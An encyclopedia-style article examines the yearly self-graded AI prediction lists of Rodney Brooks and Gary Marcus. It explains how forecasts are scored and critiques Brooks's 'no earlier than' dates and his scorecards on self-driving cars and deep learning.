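# Annual self-graded prediction lists by AI skeptics, 2018–2026

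## Self-graded prediction lists and how a forecast is scored

An annual self-graded prediction list is a set of dated forecasts whose author publishes them and reports each year which ones came true. Two writers on artificial intelligence have done this for years, both of them skeptics who think that companies and enthusiasts promise too much too soon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks posted a list on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every New Year's Day since. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has issued yearly predictions since 2024. Neither thinks AI is a sham. Brooks calls himself a "techno-realist", and Marcus expects machines with general, human-level intelligence to arrive eventually, but not soon.

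A self-grade is an author's verdict on his own prediction, and an outside grade is anyone else's verdict on the same prediction. The two can differ a good deal, partly because of who these authors are and partly because of how people score forecasts.

### Rodney Brooks

Brooks began graduate work in AI in January 1976. According to MIT CSAIL's biography page, *Rodney Brooks*, he joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and directed its AI laboratory, and then that laboratory's successor, from 1997 to 2007. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then Rethink Robotics, which sold factory robots meant to work beside people and closed in October 2018. He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots.

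Brooks's 2018 list covers self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight. Each prediction is dated "no earlier than" a year (NET), "by" a year (BY), or "not in my lifetime" (NIML), which he fixed at 2050. Brooks wrote in the original post that pundits, himself included, could spout off about AI with "no responsibility for being right or wrong". Publishing explicit dates would let people hold him to what he had said. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) added that he had also wanted to slow down expectations and "inject some reality" into a mood of irrational exuberance, and that he had promised 32 years of reviews to show he was serious. These aims conflict somewhat, because someone trying to cool the hype can use each review to argue his case as well as to grade his predictions.

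He also has a financial and reputational stake in the field. When the list appeared, he was still at Rethink and was deputy chairman of the advisory board of Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research arm. Selling robots might bias him towards optimism, since he gains when the public believes in them, but he also gains when customers doubt other companies' robots. In a July 2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) compared the robots made by his own company, Robust.AI, with the driverless taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company. Waymo has several crews of people who help its cars, while Robust.AI's robots, he wrote, "just work" without remote operators.

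The machine is Carter, a self-driving warehouse cart. The company announced in *Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar* (2026) that it had deployed more than 100 of them and that its customers included the logistics firm DHL Supply Chain. Brooks predicts that walking humanoid robots will remain too unsafe to work close to people through 2035 unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. He has decades of engineering experience behind that opinion, but a warehouse manager who shares it is also more likely to buy carts.

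### Gary Marcus

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016, according to the speaker biography in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus*. He became head of Uber's new AI Labs through the purchase and stepped down four months after the unit was created, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Head of Uber's Artificial Intelligence Labs Steps Down After Four Months* (2017).

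He and Brooks launched his next company, Robust.AI, in June 2019. Axios' *Teaching bots how the world works* (2019) placed the founders on one side of a long dispute in AI. Their opponents wanted machines to learn nearly everything from scratch through deep learning, in which a program picks up patterns from large numbers of examples. Marcus and Brooks thought a machine also needs some basic concepts about the world before it starts. In October 2020 Marcus, then chief executive, announced new funding for the company and told a business audience that relying heavily on deep learning "often fails in the real world". The company's release, *Robust.AI Raises 22.5 Million*, offered its own software as the remedy, so Marcus was then selling an alternative to the approach he criticised.

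His present stake has more to do with readers and reputation. Marcus publishes his predictions in a reader-supported newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, which had 50,000 subscribers at the start of 2025 and later, by its own count, over 123,000. He has argued in public about the limits of neural networks since 1992. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older, rule-based methods, and his lists for 2025 and 2026 both predict that it will gain ground.

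The role also has drawbacks. Replying to a journalist who had called AI skepticism fun, Marcus wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he says what he believes "often at great personal cost", with ridicule from the heads of AI companies and hate mail from their followers. That is some evidence of sincerity, but it also gives him a strong reason to want the record to vindicate him.

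Marcus can hardly demand track records from others without showing his own, and this reason for grading himself is clearest in his complaint about press coverage of Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) faulted the press for printing Musk's forecasts without checking how his earlier ones had turned out or asking what he stood to gain.

Brooks's and Marcus's predictions are less independent than they look. The two founded a company together on a shared view of what deep learning lacks, and Marcus cites Brooks on household and humanoid robots in his 2025 and 2026 lists. If both turn out to be right about humanoids, their agreement is closer to one successful forecast than two.

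### Scoring a forecast

A prediction is a claim about the future that events can show to be false, such as "It will rain in Boston on 1 March." The claim that the weather will stay interesting is too vague to qualify.

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a prediction came true. For the Boston forecast, they might require at least one millimetre in the airport's rain gauge between midnight and midnight. In 2018 Brooks wrote unusually detailed criteria for flying cars. The vehicle must be able to go anywhere a car can. Its owner must be able to travel about 100 miles in it, much of the way in the air, wearing office clothes, without a pilot's licence and without filing a plan beforehand. Even so, he conceded that precision was "almost impossible". Marcus's list for 2025 included a much vaguer prediction, that a lack of reliability "will continue to haunt generative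 AI". Two honest readers could agree on every fact about that year's chatbots and still disagree about whether this prediction came true.

The hit rate is the share of graded predictions that the judge finds correct, so eight right out of ten is 80%. People usually quote this figure, but alone it is a poor measure of forecasting skill because it ignores how hard the predictions were. Suppose one forecaster predicts "no rain" for ten June days in Phoenix and gets all ten right. Another predicts rain or no rain for ten days in a town where it rains on about half of all days, and gets seven right. The first has the higher hit rate, but those predictions gave people no useful information because June rain is rare in Phoenix.

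Measuring this requires a baseline, a simple rule or rival forecast to compare with the hit rate. In Phoenix the rule "always dry" also gets ten out of ten, so the forecaster has added nothing. In the rainy town a coin flip gets five right on average, so seven is an improvement of two. But that is weak evidence of skill on such a short list, because a coin flip gets seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time.

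Many of a skeptic's predictions have the form "this will not happen by then", and over a short span the simple rule "nothing much will change" does well on such claims. But a claim that looks obvious later may have been hard when its author made it. Brooks recalls that readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic, and three years later he noticed that some of his dates had begun to look more like "of course". A grader should therefore judge a prediction's difficulty as of the day it was published, ideally by comparing it with what other informed people were forecasting that day.

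It is easy to compare a forecaster with the wrong people. Marcus introduced his list for 2025 by contrasting it with Musk's guess that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of that year. A forecaster could do better than that just by being less optimistic about AI than Musk. Comparison with a wider range of forecasters is a better test. The writer Benjamin Todd, who is not a skeptic, graded his own March 2025 forecasts alongside those of AI researchers, company heads and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that his forecasts had been better than most but had still underestimated the pace of progress.

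Forecasters also choose their questions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he almost included a date for Bitcoin's fall to $200 but dropped it because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency. That was sensible, but such choices mean that a hit rate measures accuracy only on the questions an author felt comfortable answering.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Good calibration does not require much knowledge, since anyone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated.

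The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards calibration and knowledge together. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here are three forecasts for one day:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
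|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 0.9 | Happened (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The train will be late | 0.6 | Did not happen (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| The home team will win | 0.2 | Did not happen (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.14. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

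Squaring the errors penalizes overstated confidence. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The average penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the 70% they believe.

Neither skeptic's series gives the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score. Brooks attaches only dates to his claims. Marcus sorted his predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence, but a reader has to guess what "high" means. A miss scores 0.64 if it means 80% and 0.98 if it means 99%. If every claim is treated as a certainty, each hit scores 0 and each miss scores 1, so the Brier score is the share of misses and adds no information to the hit rate.

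### When the forecaster is also the judge

Readers who have only a forecaster's own grades can't tell an accurate forecaster from a lenient grader, even if every prediction was right. Leniency doesn't require dishonesty, since authors rereading a prediction years later will naturally take its words in the sense they had in mind.

In January 2025, seven years into his series, Brooks added a grade he calls "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened but not in the form once promised. The grade protects him in cases where a headline would count against him. In July 2026, he instead made one of his own robotaxi predictions harder to satisfy by agreeing to count services in which a remote human can step in. He explained both changes openly, but each time he was interpreting the terms of predictions on which his own record depended.

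The forecaster both counts the results and keeps the record. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus describes his tally for 2025 as "by my count". Brooks promises the original dates in his July 2026 post but gives "no earlier than 2021" for the first driverless taxi service, while the 2018 and 2021 posts both give 2022. This looks like a copying error. Anyone can catch it because the original is still online, which is a large part of why a dated public list is useful.

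Self-grading has an advantage because authors know what they meant by a term, even if its usage later changes. Brooks points out that "flying car" now covers electric helicopters that cannot move along the ground, and an outsider working from press releases might count one of those against him. He foresaw such disputes in his first post. But full resolution criteria, written at the start, give the same protection and require less trust in the author.

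An independent grader checks the predictions against events afresh, which outside coverage does not always do. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, by the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik, endorsed the results of the 2024 scorecard and supported them mostly with Brooks's own comments. Independent graders also have leanings, so Dan Luu disclosed his at the start of *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, before checking the forecasts of Zitron, a writer and fellow AI skeptic of Brooks. At the start of 2025, Marcus told readers that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was preparing a page for his predictions, a step towards having someone else judge them.

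### Timeline, 2018–2026

- 1 January 2018: Brooks posted his dated predictions.
- 1 January 2019: Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, made his first annual "self appraisal". Another scorecard followed every New Year's Day.
- 25 December 2022: Marcus offered seven "dark predictions" about GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model, in Marcus, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. He later reissued nearly the same text with GPT-5 in the title.
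- 10 March 2024: Marcus summed up his expectations for the year in a tweet containing seven predictions.
- End of 2024: Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on ten tasks that AI might or might not manage by the end of 2027.
- January 2025: Marcus reviewed his 2024 predictions and published 25 more. Brooks introduced the hemming and hawing grade.
- 26 March 2025: Brooks added five predictions about the decade from 2026 through 2035.
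- Turn of 2026: Marcus issued "six or seven" predictions for the new year, and Brooks published his eighth annual update.
- 26 July 2026: Brooks retired the long tables from his yearly post and graded seven predictions before their dates had passed. Grades of that kind are early calls.
- 6 November 2026: after a sharp fall in the stock market, Marcus (2026), in *Marcus on AI*, put out five further predictions.

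## January 2018: a roboticist's list and its date brackets

The list that Brooks posted on New Year's Day 2018 has 43 rows in three tables, one for each of his subjects. Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, gave every row an event, a date and usually a comment. Some rows have more than one date, either because he set both an earliest and a latest year or because he dated a laboratory demonstration separately from a product. That makes 53 dates in all:

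| Subject | Rows | NET dates | BY dates | NIML dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 18 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Robotics and AI | 14 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Space travel | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 36 | 10 | 6 |

The remaining date, 2025, has no label. It is for the general release of a conversational program that can keep track of a long context.

The car table covers more than its title suggests, including flying cars, the electric share of US car sales and a scheme for moving private cars through tunnels on pallets. Its central predictions are a series of steps for driverless taxis. Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one with marked stops and limits on weather and hours. Such services would not reach ten cities before 2025 or fifty before 2028. He ruled out a driverless taxi that could pick people up and drop them off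 anywhere, as Uber's drivers do, before 2032.

The predictions in the AI table range from how journalists would soon be writing about deep learning to a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog (no earlier than 2048). Those in the space table range from short tourist flights above the atmosphere to a permanent colony on Mars (no earlier than 2036).

Anyone can check some of these rows against public records, such as using sales figures to see whether electric cars reached 30% of the US market before 2027. Other rows depend on the judge's opinion. When a reader asked Brooks how he would define a dexterous robot hand, he answered, "I'll know a dexterous robot when I shake hands with it!" He also conceded that nobody could know exactly when investors had begun to want more from a start-up than deep learning.

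He planned to end his yearly reviews in 2050 because he would be 95 and suspected he would be too tired to argue about who had been right.

### Why he expected everything to take so long

Brooks thinks people underestimate how long it takes to go from showing that a technology works to getting many people to use it. He says having ideas is easy, turning them into working machines is hard, and deploying those machines at scale is harder still.

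He dated his predictions by how far each technology had already come. If nobody had demonstrated it even in a laboratory, he considered it a very long way off, even if physics allowed it. If only prototypes existed, he still considered it a long way off. If people already used versions of it at scale and the remaining work was mostly gradual improvement, he thought it might arrive fairly soon, provided anyone wanted it.

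Electric cars and reusable rockets were easy by this test. An electric car needs brakes, seats and windscreen wipers, which carmakers have spent more than a century learning to make. The engineers who land rockets upright could draw on decades of work on liquid-fuelled engines, and on steering fins that missile builders had used since the 1970s.

The Hyperloop, a plan to send passenger capsules through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, had no comparable development behind it. Its developers would have to invent the seals, the life support, the stations and a way to reach a capsule stuck a hundred miles from the nearest stop, and then persuade people to ride in a windowless capsule. Brooks marked it NIML ("not in my lifetime").

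Brooks's best example of slow adoption is IPv6, an internet addressing system that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. No technical obstacle prevented the switch. Yet in 2014, 99% of traffic still used the old system, and at the end of 2017 IPv6's share ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. Brooks admitted that, by his own rules of thumb, he would have expected everyone to be using IPv6 by about 2010. His example of slow development is SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. The company announced it in 2011 for a first flight in 2013, but didn't move it to a launch pad until the last days of 2017.

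Driverless cars had an even longer history. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. Brooks wrote that researchers then spent thirty years mostly on the driving and very little on the rest of a taxi's work, such as picking people up and dealing with them during the ride. Regulation and liability were unsettled too. He therefore said that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and that demonstrations would not count. But the taxi rows in the table don't mention profit, so once taxis with nobody at the wheel appeared, people could dispute whether the milestones had been met.

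Two examples that Brooks picked himself can't establish a general law, and SpaceX's history also includes a case that points the other way. Its smaller rocket, the Falcon 9, had flown 46 times when he wrote his list. By January 2026 it had flown 582 times, a rise of 38% a year that Brooks says he "certainly did not foresee". His framework puts reusable rockets among the easy things, so this growth doesn't contradict it, but it does suggest that the framework is more useful for ranking technologies than for predicting how fast the easy ones will spread.

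He also varied the delay he expected between demonstration and release. He allowed only two years between a laboratory demonstration of a conversational program and its general release, because millions of people already had a smart speaker to run it on. For a robot that can navigate an ordinary cluttered home, he allowed four years between the first demonstration and an expensive product, and five more before an affordable one.

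Brooks made the argument again in April 2025, writing in *Deployment at scale takes decades* (Brooks, 2025) that getting to deployment takes longer than anyone thinks. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026), he distinguishes four time scales and blames outrageously wrong forecasts on people who jump between them. He estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years just to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration.

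### What each label commits him to

NET 2021 is false if the event happens on or before 31 December 2020 and true otherwise, even if the event never happens. BY 2021 is false if the event has not happened by the end of 31 December 2021. Brooks confirmed in his first scorecard that the named year counts, so an event in 2018 satisfies BY 2018, and NET 2019 holds if the event had not happened by the end of 2018.

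NET and BY together give a range of dates. Brooks gave NET 2027 and BY 2031 for the first major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area, so that prediction fails if a city does it before 2027 or if none has done it by the end of 2031. NIML means the same as NET 2050.

A NET claim is the exact denial of a BY claim for the year before. If one person says BY 2031 and another says NET 2032 about the same event, exactly one of them is right. Two NET dates for different events don't establish which will come first. When a reader thought Brooks had put dog-like robots and dexterous hands in the wrong order, Brooks replied that he had not really specified an order, since both dates were NET.

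How hard these predictions are to get right depends on how likely the event is. Suppose an event that hasn't happened yet has a 5% chance of happening each year, starting in 2018. The probability that it doesn't happen for n years is 0.95ⁿ. NET 2021 is correct if the event doesn't happen for three years, and NET 2032 if it doesn't happen for fourteen.

| Claim | What must happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
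| NET 2021 | No event from 2018 through 2020 | 0.95³ = 0.86 |
| NET 2032 | No event from 2018 through 2031 | 0.95¹⁴ = 0.49 |
| NIML | No event from 2018 through 2049 | 0.95³² = 0.19 |
| BY 2031 | Event between 2018 and 2031 | 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51 |
| NET 2027 and BY 2031 | Event between 2027 and 2031 | 0.95⁹ − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.14 |

At these odds, the near NET date is an easy prediction, the far one has about an even chance of being right, and NIML is a bold claim. The window is bolder still, because the event could happen before or after it.

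Of Brooks's 53 dates, 42 are NET ("no earlier than") or NIML ("not in my lifetime"), so they can be wrong only if the event happens early. The 23 of these that fall before 2030 will be graded first, and they are easier to get right if each event has roughly a 5% chance of happening in a given year. He gave only five events a window. One of his ten BY dates was BY 2017, for academic grumbling about deep learning, which he said was already happening.

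The 5% is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on the figure chosen. At 1% a year, which may be too high for the Hyperloop, NIML has a 0.72 probability of holding and is a fairly safe prediction. At 50% a year, even NET 2021 has only a one in eight chance of holding. So a near date can be safe or bold, depending on how close the event looked in 2018.

Unexpected events also tend to favour "no earlier than" (NET) predictions, because they delay technologies more often than they speed them up. When the pandemic came, Brooks refused to accept it as an excuse for optimists who missed their dates. He wrote that his predictions were precisely about the unexpected having a bigger effect than other forecasters allow for. That is fair, since anyone who promises a date takes on the risk of interruptions. But it also means that some of his correct predictions were partly due to events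 that had nothing to do with robotics.

### What the car industry was promising

In 2017 a lot of people in the car business did think driverless cars were close. Brooks made a slide for his talks from a web page of predictions as it stood on 27 March that year. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, published the slide with arrows added to mark the dates that had already gone by. The page was probably Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, whose entries fit his description in order and number. These are some of them:

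| Who | Year of statement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dieter Zetsche, Daimler | 2014 | Fully autonomous vehicles could be on the market by 2025 |
| Wolfgang Epple, Jaguar Land Rover | 2014 | Fully autonomous driving within ten years |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas ready by 2018, legal approval one to three years later |
| Andrew Ng, Baidu | 2016 | Large numbers of self-driving cars on the road by 2019 |
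| nuTonomy, a taxi start-up | 2016 | Driverless taxis in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities worldwide by 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Cars without steering wheel or pedals for taxi-style fleets by 2021 |

Brooks describes these as executives' predictions "from 2017", but that is the year of his snapshot. Most of the predictions date from 2013 to 2016.

Several of these predictions conflict with Brooks's own dates. Fields predicted driverless taxis for 2021, but Brooks expected no such service, even a restricted one, before 2022. nuTonomy promised service in ten cities by 2020, while Brooks ruled out service in as many American cities before 2025.

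Workplace Insight's *Driverless vehicles will be on our roads within three years* (2018) reported industry forecasts that the consultancy BDO had averaged that summer. On average, ride-hailing firms and technology suppliers expected the technology to be ready in March 2020, and car companies expected it on 11 June 2021. Brooks's date for a first, restricted taxi service was less than seven months after the car companies' average. He disagreed with the industry mainly about the later steps, especially a taxi that goes wherever its passenger wants, which he dated a decade later.

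By January 2026, 18 of the 20 predictions on the slide had reached their deadlines, and by Brooks's account none had come true, even late. (He had counted 21 five years earlier, so he either dropped one or miscounted.) Ford had clearly missed its prediction. Brooks (2023) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo, their self-driving joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion.

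"None" is still Brooks's own verdict on his opponents, and the slide mixes very different kinds of promises. Volkswagen's head of digital strategy expected self-driving cars on the market by 2019 but didn't claim they would be Volkswagens. Toyota's promise for 2020 was only for cars that could get on and off a highway and change lanes without the driver's input, according to Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017). The US transportation secretary, who was not an executive, expected driverless cars to be in use all over the world by 2025. A lenient judge who counts taxis with remote assistance might give the secretary some credit, but Brooks gives none. An outside grader could probably change one or two verdicts this way, but the list as a whole would still fail.

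The slide is also a list of people who volunteered a date, and they were more hopeful than the more cautious people in the industry. Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* quoted an insider who said that newspapers gave anything from three years to thirty, and that the truth was "a bit of both". MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* took the carmakers' date seriously but pointed out that such cars had repeatedly been predicted to be five years away. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said five years in 2012, and Google was still saying five years in 2015. Readers of the ordinary technology press already had grounds for doubt, so disbelieving the executives took less courage than the slide alone would suggest.

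### Is "no earlier than" too safe?

Some readers think Brooks made predictions that could hardly fail. A commenter called rexreed made this complaint in January 2025 on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a thread about Brooks's new scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). The commenter gave the example of someone who says that flying cars will be in widespread use no earlier than 2025. That is "not much of a prediction", rexreed wrote, because the cars could arrive in 2060 and the forecaster could still have marked it correct in 2026. A bold forecaster would name a year and promise to be within one or two years of it.

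The example is invented, since the earliest flying-car date on Brooks's list is 2036, but its logic is right. Brooks knew BY was the riskier label. In 2018 he told a reader that he felt comfortable with all his predictions and worried only that he had used too many BYs.

Another commenter, Denzel, answered that the NET dates were counter-predictions, because publicly saying "not before 2022" contradicted the confident promises influential people were making in 2017. Brooks gave a similar account in his 2023 scorecard, where he wrote that the executives' forecasts were part of what made him publish his own.

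This defence is good wherever someone had actually promised the event sooner. In the space table, Brooks put the rival date next to his own. A trip around the Moon for two paying customers was most recently expected by the end of 2018, and he predicted no earlier than 2020. SpaceX was talking about cargo on Mars by 2022, and he predicted no earlier than 2026. He told a reader that he had included flying cars because Uber had recently claimed it would have autonomous ones by about 2020 or 2021.

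The defence fails for predictions that didn't respond to anyone else's claim. Brooks predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. When the date arrived, he called himself "technically correct" and added that no one seemed to be working on the idea. Reserved lanes had been his own hope for how such cars would reach the freeways, so getting this prediction right shows very little about his judgement.

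A hit rate gives the predictions about the Moon trip and the freeway lane equal weight, and outside coverage has tended to do the same. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) summarized three of Brooks's spaceflight claims and noted that the deadlines had passed, "making the predictions accurate". It did not identify which of the three anyone had disputed.

Denzel's defence also doesn't address a second problem, which is that people read a NET date as a rough estimate of when the thing will happen. One reader in 2018 took NET 2032, for astronauts on Mars using supplies landed earlier, to mean a crewed mission "by 2032", and called it completely unrealistic. Brooks himself uses both meanings. In July 2026 he called his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", and in the next sentence he expected to tick them off in 2032 and 2036 as "not wrong". He is correct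 both times, because he judges the dates first as estimates and then as lower limits, but he can be marked wrong only on the lower limits. He partly acknowledged this in his first scorecard, where he proposed a pale blue for NET claims that hold but then run years late.

Probabilities would have resolved most of the ambiguity in Brooks's dates. Someone involved with the forecasting site Metaculus asked under the original post whether each date marked a 50% chance or some other probability. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" the NET ("no earlier than") events would not happen before their dates. He told another reader, "I'm sure I will be wrong about many things". The two statements are hard to reconcile because most of the list consists of NET claims.

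Taken literally, certainty about 36 NET dates is a very strong claim. A forecaster who was 95% sure of each of 36 independent claims should expect about two misses and would have only a 16% chance of none. Brooks's claims aren't independent, since a single breakthrough in driving software could prove several wrong at once. This makes it somewhat more likely that he would have no misses, and also more likely that he would have many. He most likely meant "very confident" and didn't intend a number.

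The list gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell which predictions the roboticist was nearly certain of and which he only thought likely. Two forecasters, one 60% sure and the other 99% sure, could both have written NET ("no earlier than") 2032 for a driverless taxi that can go anywhere, and they would have received the same grade.

He had some reason to be wary of figures. Elsewhere in the post he wrote that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, then admitted that he had made up the percentage and couldn't justify it. But he was willing to commit to 53 dates, which are also figures. If he had given three dates with probabilities for the taxi, such as a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2050, readers would have known how early or late it would have to arrive to surprise him.

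## 2019–2024: the first scorecards and the predictions about deep learning

Since the 2018 list has dates but no probabilities, Brooks can only grade a claim as right, too optimistic or too pessimistic. He promised never to edit the original post, and its typos are still there. For each scorecard he copied the three tables, added dated comments in the last column and coloured any date that had arrived. In January 2020 Brooks explained the colours:

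| Colour | Meaning | First used |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The claim held | January 2019 |
| Red | He was too pessimistic: the event came before he said it could | January 2021 |
| Light blue | A NET date held, but the event is still missing years later | January 2022 |
| Blue | He was too optimistic: a BY date passed without the event | January 2023 |

Here, "optimistic" and "pessimistic" describe only how soon someone expects an event to happen. If Brooks predicts that newspapers will turn against a technology by 2020 and they don't do so until 2022, he was "too optimistic".

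Brooks's light blue rating partly addresses the complaint that NET dates are too safe. He first used it for the driverless freeway lane, which nobody was trying to build, only a year after the predicted date. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) grouped garages where cars park themselves with the freeway lane. He had assumed others would share his enthusiasm for both ideas, and asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" A year later he still marked the garage prediction correct. He has no rule for how late an event must be before he changes a rating from green to light blue.

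Brooks sometimes grades a prediction before its date. In January 2019 he graded the one about a tourist trip around the Moon a year early, because SpaceX had switched to an unfinished rocket and moved the launch to 2023. Brooks (2024) graded the Hyperloop prediction 26 years early, after the company Hyperloop One shut down.

The wording of the predictions has not changed, except for the copying error made in January 2022 in the date of the first driverless taxi service. The error did not affect the grade, because Brooks did not call the prediction correct until that month, and by then both the right and wrong dates had arrived.

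### Fourteen greens and one red

In the 2019 and 2020 scorecards, he marked five predictions green each year and none in any other color. His comments show that he did so because academics and the technical press had written about the limits of deep learning, and Virgin Galactic had flown people to the edge of space in December 2018. In addition, no American rocket had carried people into orbit that year, and the Moon trip was not going ahead.

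The totals in the next two scorecards are unreliable. Both still list five greens, and the introduction for 2021 also lists no reds, although Brooks concedes one later in the same post. He had evidently copied the paragraph from the year before without updating it. On 1 January 2023 he counted 14 greens, four of them new, which implies ten a year earlier. He also counted one red and the first blue. The blue was for his prediction that two companies would have launched people into orbit on American rockets by 2022, which SpaceX had done but Boeing had not.

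Brooks doesn't list the 14, but counting each row once in his comments also gives 14, with three about cars, six about AI and five about spaceflight. None of the six AI predictions marked green required a machine to do anything new. Five were about what academics, journalists or the field as a whole would think, and the sixth was that a certain laboratory demonstration would not happen before 2023.

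The prediction Brooks marked red was that venture capitalists would not realize before 2021 that a good investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning", meaning an existing business with deep learning added. In January 2021 he decided that many of them had already realized it. He said he had written the prediction out of frustration with investors, which he called "stupid of me". This was probably also the prediction he had worried about a year earlier, when he told readers that one of his dates might be too pessimistic but wouldn't say which.

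The claim has no resolution criteria that an outsider could apply, so nobody could have forced him to make this admission. But he cited no funding figures for it, and a year later, in the 2022 scorecard, he gave some evidence against it when he complained of "massive funding" for Wayve and Waabi, two start-ups trying to solve driving almost entirely through machine learning. If investors were still funding such companies, his original claim may have been right. His one red counts in favour of his honesty, but it rests on the same kind of personal impression as several of his greens.

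### What the press would say

These are the predictions about deep learning and conversation, with the grades Brooks gave them:

| Claim | Date | Self-grade |
|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Correct |
| The technical press reports on those limits | BY 2018 | Correct |
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Correct |
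| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic |
| Press and researchers outgrow the Turing test and Asimov's laws | NET 2022 | Correct |
| A "next big thing" emerges beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct |
| A conversational agent carries long-term context | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic on deployment |

Brooks was generous in grading his prediction that the popular press would declare the era of deep learning over. In January 2020 he thought that outside contributors were doing so but that reporters were not quite there, though Axios and WIRED were getting close. A year later he wrote "So we are there", relying mainly on an article in The Economist headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". Recognizing a technology's limits is much weaker than declaring its era over, and Brooks had already made a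 separate prediction about stories on limits. He also conceded that hype still dominated the coverage. Unless someone can find a story from 2020 that declared the era over, the prediction looks like a miss.

The prediction was about what newspapers would print, so deep learning's later success doesn't count against it. But a reader who took it as a guide to the technology would have been badly misled. ChatGPT, which runs on deep learning, appeared less than two years after Brooks marked the claim correct.

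Brooks made a safer prediction that the press and researchers would not move beyond the Turing test and Asimov's three laws as measures of progress before 2022. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The three laws are rules of conduct that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots. In January 2022 Brooks still saw both in the popular press, so his prediction held. He expected the change to come that year and asked in brackets whether he was "guilty of confirmation bias".

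In January 2023 Brooks noted that coverage of ChatGPT had left out the Turing test, and in January 2024 he declared that the predicted change had happened, citing a story in Nature. Neither comment mentions Asimov. A year later, a commenter in the Hacker News thread on *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* was still arguing against Brooks by pointing out that OpenAI had "passed the language Turing test". None of this affects the green rating, which depended only on the years before 2022.

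### Were language models "beyond deep learning"?

The most disputed grade is for Brooks's prediction of the emergence of the "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning," which he expected no earlier than 2023 and no later than 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. He also predicted that there would be many claims to the title before 2023, none of which would succeed.

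In January 2024 Brooks judged his prediction correct. He identified the next big thing as large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and thought this was clear by March 2023. The key paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, 2017), introduced the transformer, the network design that LLMs use. Brooks admitted to being "a little lucky" with the year and luckier still with the paper. A few days later, Hiltzik repeated the grade as fact in the Los Angeles Times.

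The same Hacker News commenter, sashank_1509, called the prediction "clearly false", arguing that LLMs are deep learning on a larger scale and that the field had been building on deep learning since 2012.

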